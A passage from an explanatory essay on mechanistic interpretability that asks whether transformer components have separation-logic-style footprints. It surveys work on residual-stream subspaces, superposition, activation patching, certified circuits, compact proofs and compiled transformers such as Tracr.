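Blocks remove the algebraic difficulty, because a block that contains 0 still exists, just as a memory cell would. A component that resets a block from 5 to 0 has that block in its footprint, so no fact about the block's contents can be the frame for that component. In separation logic, a thread has to own a cell before it can dispose of it, but nothing in a transformer's architecture stops a component from erasing information that a later one needs. Showing that a particular write reaches the component that reads it would require checking every component in between, including those that erase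 only on some inputs.

### Attention and other positions

A head also reads from other token positions, so its footprint may include parts of several streams. For each position j, the head computes a score sⱼ from its query at the current position and the key at j. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The sum in the denominator includes every position the head can attend to, so a change at one position alters the weights of all the others. If three positions each score 0, each weight is one third. Suppose a write at the third position raises its score to 0.69, whose exponential is about 2. The weights become one quarter, one quarter and one half. The first position now contributes 25% less to the head's output, although nothing has changed there or in the query.

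A head's attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, because raising every score by the same amount multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Ruscio and Thompson obtain the corresponding result for training, that a uniform change in the scores does not affect the loss. A change that all positions share can therefore leave the head's output unchanged, provided that the values do not change too.

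A program that runs y := [x] reads only one cell. An attention head can only approximate this, because it weights a position with score s in proportion to exp(s), which is never zero. If one position's score is 10 higher than those of a thousand others, the others together receive about 4% of the attention. That position is then a reasonable approximate footprint for the head's reads, as long as the precondition includes its lead in score and the values at the other positions are not too large.

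Some positions lie outside the footprint. In language models like GPT-2, a head gives later positions an attention weight of exactly zero. An MLP layer uses only its own position. Normalisation doesn't change this, because it treats each position separately. These footprints hold exactly for all inputs, but they are coarse, since a single position in GPT-2 small includes all 768 numbers in its residual stream.

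## Do trained networks keep their components to separate parts of the activations?

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small cannot all have private blocks of the residual stream, but each head may use only a few directions, and different heads may use different ones. Millière and Buckner (2024) describe transformers this way in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, comparing the stream at each position to addressable memory, where heads read and write small subspaces "that may not overlap with one another". If this were right, heads would almost have footprints. Measurements on trained models give much stronger evidence that the subspaces are small than that they don't overlap.

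### Narrow channels between heads

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", a model should continue with "Ann". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified the main heads involved. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) detects when a name is repeated. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to write a signal to the residual stream. Head 9.9, a mover head, reads the signal, attends less to the repeated name and copies the other name into the prediction.

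Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried to find these connections from the weights alone. They first applied the same ratio as Wang's coupling coefficient to whole heads, but pairs of heads that interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction. A head's matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts. One part of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to head 9.9. Head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two parts. These channels therefore have one or two dimensions, in a stream of 768.

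To check that the channels matter, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more strongly attention head 9.9 attends to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring part of an inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14%. Keeping only the highest-scoring part of each inhibition head reduced it from about 0.7 to 0.3. The narrow channels therefore carry much of the signal, but more than half of the effect depends on the rest of the inhibition heads' output.

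The signal works rather like a pointer. Setting head 8.10's output to a large positive value along its channel made the mover head avoid one of the two positions in the list of names, whichever name was there, and a large negative value made it avoid the other. The same mechanism operates when the model has to name the one item missing from a repeated list. In that task, three inhibition parts span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of the space correspond to different items. With nine or ten items, the regions become small and fragmented, and the model often fails. Moving the activations to the right region by hand raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%.

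Several inhibition heads write to the channel, and a search of the weights found four more heads with parts that write strongly to directions head 9.9 reads. One of them, head 8.3, seems to mark words that would plausibly continue the text. Adding large multiples of its output direction changed how head 9.9 divided its attention between the names, but removing that part of head 8.3 on ordinary prompts changed the difference in attention by less than 0.01. Two heads can therefore both be able to affect a third and still hardly interfere with each other in practice.

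Merullo and colleagues found a similar one-dimensional channel in another small model, Pythia-160M, so narrow channels are common enough to study. However, they found none in the one case they examined where an earlier head affects the keys of a later one.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) suggest why such channels form. They trained a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. They then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the current position and another at an earlier one. After training, these two features were perpendicular to all the others, which had moved into the remaining eight dimensions. Overlap would have made the head react to the wrong features, which would have done more harm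 than squeezing the unrelated features together.

This is the kind of separation a footprint requires, but the toy network has only one head. In the same paper, a head that used 40 of 100 features in a 50-dimensional space also separated those 40 from the rest, leaving 10 dimensions for the other 60 features. A model with 144 heads that use different features would soon run out of dimensions. The explanation does imply that a head's attention to a given pair of tokens should depend on only a few of its singular directions, and the researchers confirmed this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

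### Subspaces that act like variables

Researchers can also look for separate blocks without starting from any component. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from features that exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", it is not "a", so the directions for these two features can overlap with little loss of information. The previous token and the topic of the text are always both present, so overlap between their directions would lose information. A network should therefore put mutually exclusive features into one subspace and keep the subspaces for different groups perpendicular. Each subspace would then hold one value at a time, like a program variable.

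A toy network learned to keep two groups of features in separate parts of its activations. It had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions, 20 in each group, with at most one feature from each group present at a time. After training, features from different groups were always perpendicular, while features in the same group overlapped.

For real models, Huang and Hahn rotate the axes of the stream and cut them into blocks. They adjust the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. This distance is small when a block contains one whole variable, because the points gather around a limited set of values. If a block mixes pieces of two variables, the points form many more combinations and lie further apart. When the contents of two blocks remain strongly dependent, the procedure merges the blocks.

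They tested the result on GPT-2 small with patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one respect, such as the previous token, and replaced the contents of one block in the first run with those from the second. If a single block stores the previous token, replacing its contents should produce nearly all of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and approaches 1 when a single block has the whole effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

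| Way of dividing the stream | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components, better of two arrangements | 0.38 |
| Clusters of features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.56 |
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.71 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find features in activations. The scores averaged 0.71 but ranged from 0.38 to 0.90, so some information remained fairly dispersed. After layer 4, one block consistently represented the current token, and others represented the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic.

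The method also separated two sources of knowledge in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model. The prompts stated something false, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for his field. The model repeated the false statement about 60% of the time and otherwise answered from stored knowledge. The researchers then replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional block of the 1,536-dimensional stream with those from a run about an invented person, of whom the model had no stored knowledge. After this change, the model always repeated the false statement. When the contents came from a run in which only the earlier statement named an invented person, the rate did not change. A different block, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying from the text.

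These are the best candidates so far for the perpendicular blocks that a footprint needs. But the method requires perpendicular blocks from the start, so a poor score is the only sign that two variables overlap. It also divides each layer's stream separately, whereas the definition of a footprint uses the same blocks for every component. And locating the previous token in a block does not show that a particular head reads only that block. Huang and Hahn suggest using the weights to find which blocks each head reads and writes, but leave this for future work.

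### Directions that matter only when patched

Patching a subspace can give a false impression of where a network stores information, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023. For example, suppose a stream has two numbers. The first varies from input to input, but no later component reads it. A later component reads the second, which is 0 on all ordinary inputs. Two inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

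Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes, replacing the first activation's value along it with the second's. The result is (0, −1). Because the second number is no longer 0, the patch activates a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, and the output changes. The diagonal therefore appears to store the difference between the two inputs, although the network does not use that difference.

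Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers some explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its subspaces.

The two sides agree about what the patch does to the activations. Whether the patch is evidence about a footprint depends on which inputs the footprint is meant to cover. The later component reads the second number, so its footprint for all inputs includes that number. Its footprint for ordinary text can leave the number out, under the precondition that the number is 0. A patch that violates this precondition gives no information about the footprint for ordinary text.

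The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search may find a dormant pathway. Merullo and colleagues took their directions from the weights. Patching these directions removed 97.5% of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name and made the model switch names in 35% of cases. They compare this with Makelov's results on the same two measures, where a baseline direction scored −8% and 0%, and a direction optimised for the purpose scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions from the weights have most of the effect of the optimised direction, although they were not selected for it. Huang and Hahn argue that their method would avoid the diagonal too, because it looks for blocks that are as independent as possible, and in the example the contents of the two diagonal directions determine each other.

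### How much interference there is

Both lines of work find some separation, but superposition limits it. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that compress a list of features and reconstruct it. When all five features in the list were usually present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and ignored the others. Networks stored more features, with some interference between them, when the features were rarely present.

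Five equally important features, for example, can form a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. A feature of strength 1 then adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and −0.81 to the readings of the other two. A function that subtracts 0.31 from each reading and replaces negative results with 0 removes both errors and leaves a true reading of 0.69. But this keeps the features separate only when one is present at a time. If two are present with a third between them, the third gets a false reading of 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31.

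Olah and colleagues trained pairs of such networks from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections were similar in both networks, but the interference weights differed, as expected if they depend on how the features happened to fit together. In a more complicated toy network, useful and interference weights had similar sizes, so discarding the small ones could not separate them.

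*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports the most direct measurement in a language model. The model has one layer, a stream of 256 dimensions and no normalisation. Its 2.9 million parameters produce about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, because anything written to the stream can affect anything that reads from it. The researchers estimated how much each connection changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, then removed those with the least effect.

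Removing 70% of the connections raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which means that the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, lowering that probability by about 10%. Most of the possible interactions therefore hardly matter on ordinary text. The remaining 15% are still some 50 million connections, about 17 times the number of parameters, so they don't give a short list of what each component uses. Helpful and harmful connections also occurred at every size, so one can't tell from the weights alone which overlaps could be ignored.

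In MLP layers, the same trade-off appears among neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas. To compute "A and B", such a network sends both inputs to the same few neurons. Each neuron adds the inputs, subtracts about 1 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Different pairs of inputs use different but overlapping sets of neurons.

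Suppose "A and B" uses neurons 4 and 10, while "C and D" uses neurons 4 and 7. If only A and C are true, neuron 4 receives 2 and outputs 1, although neither formula is true. Neurons 7 and 10 each receive 1 and output 0, so a later layer that averages each pair gets 0.5, which is still distinguishable from the 1 that a true formula would produce. With more overlap, it would not be. Adler and colleagues found that the networks computed accurately while the overlaps were small, but lost accuracy once a problem needed more of these sets than the neurons could accommodate. The networks did not switch to another method when this happened. An approximate footprint can fail in the same way, since its error may stay small until the layer is nearly full.

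### Erased outputs and removed normalisation

Components also share directions by using them one after the other. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints in the weights that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. In 2023, James Dao and colleagues confirmed this in a four-layer transformer, where later components consistently removed the output of an earlier head. Their finding exposed a weakness in a popular method that measures each component's direct effect on the prediction. The method gives the earlier head a large effect and the erasing heads an opposite one, although the two cancel and the information never reaches the model's output by that route.

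Normalisation affects separateness more generally, because every write changes the divisor for every later read. In 2025, Luca Baroni and colleagues tested whether language models need it by removing all the normalisation layers from every size of GPT-2, then training the models a little further so that they could adjust. The loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03 nats, which is a drop of about 3% in the probability of the correct token. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* never had normalisation, and every direct path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

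So this coupling can be removed with little effect on performance, at least up to the size of GPT-2 XL. Researchers who want exact footprints can study or deploy the modified model, though claims about it may not apply to the original, whose weights are slightly different. The modified model's components still overlap in the stream, and its softmax still couples positions. Baroni's team also found that attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of a patch from gradients, hardly became more accurate without normalisation, so other parts of the network must cause most of its errors.

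### Few interactions on one input

Interference in the weights matters less for a single input, because a feature that is absent adds nothing to the activations. Researchers have used this fact since 2025 in attribution graphs, whose nodes are the features present on one input and whose edges show how much each feature contributed directly to others and to the prediction. They build these graphs by replacing the MLP layers with a substitute made of interpretable features and holding the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for that input. Olah and colleagues say they studied these graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens, so the connections between them went unused.

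An attribution graph of this kind takes the attention weights as given. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces where those weights come from, using a method called ACC++. For each head that attends strongly to some token, ACC++ splits every earlier component's output along the head's singular directions, then removes the most influential pieces one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges in a graph, and the method repeats the procedure for the components that wrote them.

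On indirect object identification, the graphs had on average 154 edges in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, which has about twenty times as many parameters. On a task about gendered pronouns, Gemma's graphs had seven. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting MLP layers, token positions or the 64 directions of each head. Most of the signals that ACC++ found used a single direction. The number of edges depends heavily on the method, since an earlier version that treated softmax more crudely produced graphs with about 7,000 edges for Gemma on the same task.

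The weights and the activity can also go into one score. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, divide a weight matrix into many small parts that each read one direction and write one direction, and that are active only on some tokens. Their score for the interaction of two parts is the product of two factors:

- how strongly the first part writes, on average, at the moments when the second is active, and
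- how well the direction that the first writes matches the direction that the second reads.

Two parts that overlap by 0.5 but are never active together score 0, whereas the coupling coefficient would count their overlap in full. Cao and colleagues applied the division to Qwen-3-8B, using 36,864 parts for one attention matrix, of which an average of 32 were active per token, fewer than one in a thousand. Because they chose the figure of 32, it shows that the matrix can be described sparsely but doesn't establish how sparsely it operates.

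These short lists may not be footprints. ACC++ shows that a head stops attending to a token when certain signals are missing. To establish a footprint, one would have to keep those signals, change everything else and find that the head's output stays the same. The first result doesn't guarantee the second, because a signal absent on this prompt might redirect the head's attention if it appeared. Removing components can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified GPT-2 small's heads for indirect object identification and found backup heads that take over when the mover heads are removed.

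The lists also change with the input. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on which of the two names comes first, while Pythia-160M's signals vary with small changes in wording. When they translated the task into several languages, the models largely used the same heads in each, but the signals those heads received often differed. A footprint for head 9.9 that covered all of these prompts would have to include all of the signals, and nobody has measured how quickly the footprint grows as it covers more kinds of text.

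These measurements do not support exact footprints for attention heads that hold for all inputs, apart from the limits on token positions that the architecture imposes. They best support approximate footprints, with a margin of error averaged over inputs that resemble ordinary text. A loss of 0.01 nats after removing 70% of the connections is compatible with a large error on a rare input, and a much larger one on an input designed to make the interference add up. Footprints for single inputs may well be smaller still, but experiments to establish them must vary the rest of the activations rather than delete the part that seems to matter.

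## Can it be shown that a circuit does not depend on the rest of the network?

Someone who proposes a circuit claims that certain components produce a behaviour and that the others do not matter. To test the second claim, researchers patch all the other components and let the circuit run as usual. If the output stays the same, they conclude that the circuit does not depend on the rest of the network.

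Patching usually replaces a component's activations with zeros, their average over a dataset, or its activations on another input. Each patch tests the circuit in one context, whereas the frame rule covers every separate context. Suppose a circuit computes a, one outside component has activation r, and the network's output is a + max(0, r − 1). If r averages 0.2, zero patching and mean patching both leave the output at a, so neither reveals the dependence. But when r is 3, the output is a + 2. If r exceeds 1 on one input in a thousand, patching with activations from a hundred random inputs will miss the dependence about nine times out of ten.

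A circuit can also fail a test that it should pass. If a component's activation is always −1 or 1, its average may be 0, and a circuit that fails when the component is set to 0 may still work on every real input.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the result of a patching experiment as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and patches, and gives confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers check the results repeatedly and stop early. The simplest bound, which assumes the number of runs is fixed in advance, requires about 18,400 runs to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Even a precise estimate doesn't show that the circuit works in every context, since an average of 0.99 is compatible with complete failure in one context out of a hundred.

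### Every context near an input

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample of contexts with a continuous set. Let x be a reference input, such as an image, and let Z be the set of all images that differ from x by at most ε in any pixel. Write f_G(x) for the output of the whole network G, and f_C(x | α) for the output when the components of circuit C run on x and all others have the fixed activations α. The circuit is patching-robust if, for every chosen reference input x and every α that the outside components can have on some image in Z,

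‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance. The circuit sees image x while the rest of the network behaves as if it saw a nearby image z, and no choice of z may move the output by more than δ.

Z contains far too many images to try one by one, so Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that every input in a set leads to an output within given limits. Verifiers normally handle one network with one input, so the researchers combine two copies of the network into a larger one:

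- The first copy is the whole network, running on z, which may vary within Z.
- The second copy runs only the circuit, on x. Each component outside the circuit takes its activation from the same component in the first copy.

The verifier has to prove that the second copy's output stays within δ of f_G(x), which the researchers compute beforehand. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the activations, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the output stays within δ, it splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being zero or positive, and bounds each case separately. It finishes with a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

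The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the remaining circuit still passes the test. Hadad and colleagues ran this search with zero patching, with mean patching and with the verifier. They then used the verifier to check the circuits from the first two searches. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and filters, units that detect one small pattern across an image, for TaxiNet (runway images for steering an aircraft), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

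| Dataset | Components | Zero patching: size, share robust | Mean patching: size, share robust | Certified: size | Certified: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 20.0, 58% | 19.2, 56% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8, 57% | 5.4, 63% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 32.6, 38% | 33.4, 41% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 65.1, 46% | 64.1, 33% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |

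The certified circuits are all robust and about as large as the others. Zero and mean patching took less than a second per circuit, but many of their circuits failed when the rest of the network received an almost identical image. The percentages exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of those on CIFAR-10 and 12% of those on MNIST.

None of these circuits is a short explanation. The certified ones contain half of the network's components on MNIST and nine tenths on CIFAR-10.

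The size of a certified circuit also depends on how many contexts it must withstand. On MNIST, the average certified circuit had 11 neurons when ε was 0.005, 17 when it was 0.01 and 23 when it was 0.05. At 0.05, only about 1% of the circuits found by zero or mean patching were robust. If Z contained only x, every circuit would pass, even an empty one, because the patch would give each outside component the activation it already had. In a related experiment, one search did return an empty circuit. When Z is small, a certified circuit may omit a component that the output depends on, merely because that component's activation hardly varies near x.

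### Compared with the frame rule

| | Frame rule | Patching-robust circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | every state that satisfies P | the chosen reference inputs |
| Contexts | every separate piece of heap | activations that some input in Z produces |
| Result | Q holds exactly | the output moves by at most δ |
| Effect on the context | R stays true | no claim |
| Work for a new case | none, once the language's commands are known to be local | a new verifier query |

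The definition of a footprint in the residual stream has two conditions, one on what a component changes and one on what its output depends on. Patching robustness approximates the second condition. It cannot establish the first, because the patch holds the outside activations fixed and so hides any effect the circuit would have on them.

### When a larger circuit does worse

A larger circuit may match the network less well than a smaller one. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if, whenever a circuit passes, every larger circuit passes too. With a monotonic test, their search ends with a circuit that would fail if they removed any further set of components. Otherwise, the search can stop while there is still a set of components they could remove.

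Zero patching is not monotonic. In one example, a network has the components v₁ = max(0, x), v₂ = max(0, x) and v₃ = x, and its output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃. For x between 0 and 1, the output is x. The circuit with only v₃ also gives x, so it passes. Adding v₁ makes the output 2x, so the larger circuit fails. A search that starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time never finds the small circuit, because removing any one of the three changes the output.

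Safety monotonicity means that a command that is safe on a heap is also safe on any larger heap. This has a similar form, but the state grows while the command stays the same. Enlarging a circuit moves a component out of the context, so the component has its true activation on x instead of a patched one. The larger circuit still works if the smaller one was already required to work with that activation combined with every possible patch of the remaining components.

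Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined test, which varies the circuit's input within Z and takes patches from inputs in Z′, is monotonic if Z′ includes Z and the activations are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if some components can have the values α on one input in Z′, and other components can have the values α′ on another, then a single input in Z′ produces both.

The small network violates the second condition because v₁ and v₂ are always equal. When both take their values from z, they cancel, so the circuit containing only v₃ passes for every z. Once v₁ is added to the circuit, it has the value x while v₂ still has the value z, and the output becomes 2x − z. Testing every reachable context therefore doesn't guarantee monotonicity.

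Any two heaps with no address in common can be joined, but a network's activations can't always be combined this way, because its components compute them from the same input. Strictly, a network with several layers can meet the condition only if its later layers are constant, because the first layer's activations determine all the later ones. A verifier could restore the condition by letting every outside component vary independently within its range, but this would add contexts that no input produces, and the circuits would probably have to grow to withstand them. In the experiments on MNIST, no circuit was smaller than a lower bound that holds for monotonic tests, so the missing condition caused no visible problem there.

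When activations are linked, two circuits with no component in common can also both pass. Another toy network in the same paper adds six components modulo 2: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0. The network's output is x₂. The circuit with only v₁ computes x₂, and so does the circuit with v₂ and v₄. Both still give x₂ in every context that a single input can produce, because the components left out always sum to 0. The earlier argument that the overlap of two footprints is itself a footprint fails here, because linked activations cannot be combined freely. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that certifying a circuit does not show that it is the one true circuit.

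### Proofs from explanations

Hadad and colleagues do not need to explain how a circuit works, but their certificates cover only inputs near the chosen ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such an explanation to prove a bound that holds for all inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the head copies what it attends to.

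In each proof, a program computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the bound holds for any weights. The parts the explanation leaves out get whatever values make the network perform worst, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It amounts to patching with the worst context instead of zeros or averages, so the result holds in every context.

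Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that treats the choice of what to attend to and the copying as separate paths takes only about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. The best of the even shorter proofs takes about 2 million and guarantees at least 70.2%.

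Some of the loss comes from considering the parts separately. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, with y between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but a prover that minimizes each term separately gets 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10. Moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first avoids this loss. Without this step, the guarantee would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

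A worse problem arises when approximations pass through several matrices. The head's attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, in which one direction has a strength of about 7,800 and the next strongest has 13. Keeping only the strongest direction therefore causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four matrices and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

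For example, suppose the first approximation leaves an error of length 0.1, and the next matrix stretches one direction by 100 and leaves all others as they are. If the error lies in one of the other directions, it stays at 0.1, but a prover who knows only its length must allow for an error as long as 10. A prover who also knew which direction the matrix stretches, and that the error lies outside it, could keep the bound at 0.1. A footprint contains this kind of information. However, Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in real networks, and they suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of the typical case.

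Combining many parts does not always make a bound worse. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, with the attention weights held constant. They found that the 512 neurons of the MLP layer together approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. A standard bound on the error of such approximations covers all inputs at once and takes an amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters. If the rectangles have equal widths, doubling their number halves this bound. The bound shows that the error is smaller than the quantity computed, which is a low standard, but it does not require running the network on every pair of numbers.

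### Axioms for explanations in stages

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, ask what evidence should support an explanation made of several steps. They divide the network into stages and the explanation, a program that people can read, into the same number of steps. For each stage, one function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms must each hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution:

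- Prefix equivalence: after any number of stages, the translated activations equal the program's symbols.
- Component equivalence: each step of the program, given the translated activations that enter the corresponding stage, produces the symbols for what leaves it.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing the first few stages with the program leaves the network's output unchanged.
- Component replaceability: replacing any single stage leaves the output unchanged.

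Component equivalence does not imply prefix equivalence with the same ε, because each step can add errors. But the prefix is right on any input where every step is right, so if ten steps are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the prefix is wrong on at most 10%. The errors add up like error credits. They are not magnified the way errors in matrices are, because a symbol either matches or doesn't.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the approach on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables. Each clause requires at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "x₀ is true or x₁ is false". The model is right 99.76% of the time. Its first layer parses the clauses and stores each one at the position of its second condition. Its second layer reads those positions and in effect tries the possible assignments of true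 and false to the variables, of which there are at most 32.

The replaceability axioms also test independence. Translating activations into symbols and back erases everything the symbols do not record. If the output stays the same, the later stages did not depend on the erased information. But the translation back produces only one activation vector for each symbol, so this again tests independence in a single context. The researchers also check the axioms only on a sample of formulas.

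### How large the networks have been

The largest network in which Hadad and colleagues certified circuits is their traffic-sign network, with about 273,000 parameters, and none of their networks is a transformer. The compact proofs of Gross and Yip cover one-layer transformers, and Palumbo's team analysed a two-layer transformer. Researchers have certified much larger models, but those certificates guarantee something else.

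*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search for circuits in GPT-2 small many times on random parts of a dataset and keeps the components that the search selects almost every time. The method certifies, with high confidence, that the resulting circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a few examples in the dataset. It does not show that the circuit is independent of the rest of the model.

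*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies bounds on a head's attention weights when every number in the input's embedding may change slightly, for models up to GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). Earlier work had labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated names. With changes of up to 0.0005, the paper certifies that head 0.10 keeps its main target on all 60 prompts tested, but certifies this for head 0.1 on only one. The certificates do not separate a head from the rest of the network, and for deeper layers the method relies on a sampled estimate of one error term. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a certificate at that scale covers no other actual sentence.

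Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, directly verified small circuits in a model with about 8,000 parameters. At the scale of GPT-2 small, he first had to rebuild the model by removing normalisation, using a form of attention that can give exact zeros, and replacing the retained attention heads with short programs. In the rebuilt model, a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Everything outside the circuit is set to zero, so this again tests a single context, although the proof covers every change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream. For closing brackets, a task that differs only in its symbols, the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 heads.

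## Can networks be built so that their components have footprints?

The training of GPT-2 small did not require a head to keep to particular directions of the residual stream, but researchers have built other networks that impose such requirements. The strictest designs give every component an exact footprint, but these networks are tiny. Looser designs restrict only part of what a component reads or writes, and some of these work in models with billions of parameters.

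### Transformers compiled from programs

RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can do. Its variables hold one value for each token position. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights without training. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable, and reserves them for that variable throughout the network.

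One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds a variable called is_x, and the last holds the answer. An MLP layer reads the token and writes 1 or 0 to is_x, and an attention head then averages is_x over the positions so far. For the text "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

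These components have exact footprints for all inputs. The MLP layer's footprint consists of the input dimensions and is_x. The layer neither depends on the answer dimension nor changes it, because the connecting weights are zero. Tracr also leaves out normalisation, which would make every component depend on the whole stream.

Compiled networks have to be wide, because a variable keeps its dimensions for the whole run even if only one layer uses it. A variable with fifty possible values usually takes fifty dimensions. Someone also has to write the program first, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

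They then tried to make the compiled models narrower. A single matrix squeezed the stream into fewer dimensions whenever a component wrote to it and expanded it again whenever a component read from it. Training adjusted only this matrix and penalised any difference from the original model in the final answer or in the output of each layer. For the program that counts "x", six dimensions worked as well as 14. In an eight-dimensional version, the variables the computation needs mostly kept their own dimensions, while the variables for positions overlapped.

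A program that sorts numbers fared worse. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled model stores each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to store it as a magnitude along a single dimension. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. So training changed how the network stored a variable, even though it began with perfect separation and the training penalised such changes.

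### Programs that a network learns

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps Tracr's separate variables but lets training find the program. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each attention head has three switches, which select one variable each for its queries, keys and values. The model appends the head's result to the stream as a new variable. Nothing is overwritten, so each write resembles the command x := cons(v), which puts a value into an unused cell.

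The heads also use hard attention, so each attends only to the closest position whose key matches its query. The head still has to compare its query with the key at every position it can attend to, but it copies a value from only one position, much as y := [x] does.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch that is either on or off, so during training each switch is a set of probabilities that gradually sharpen. Friedman and colleagues then keep the most probable settings and convert the model into a Python program that behaves identically. In a toy task, the input alternates letters and numbers, and the model must recall which number followed a letter earlier, so "a1b2b2a" should give 1. The trained program has two heads. The first copies the previous token into a new variable. The second reads that variable and the token, finds a number that followed the same letter, and copies it. The program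 made no errors on the test set.

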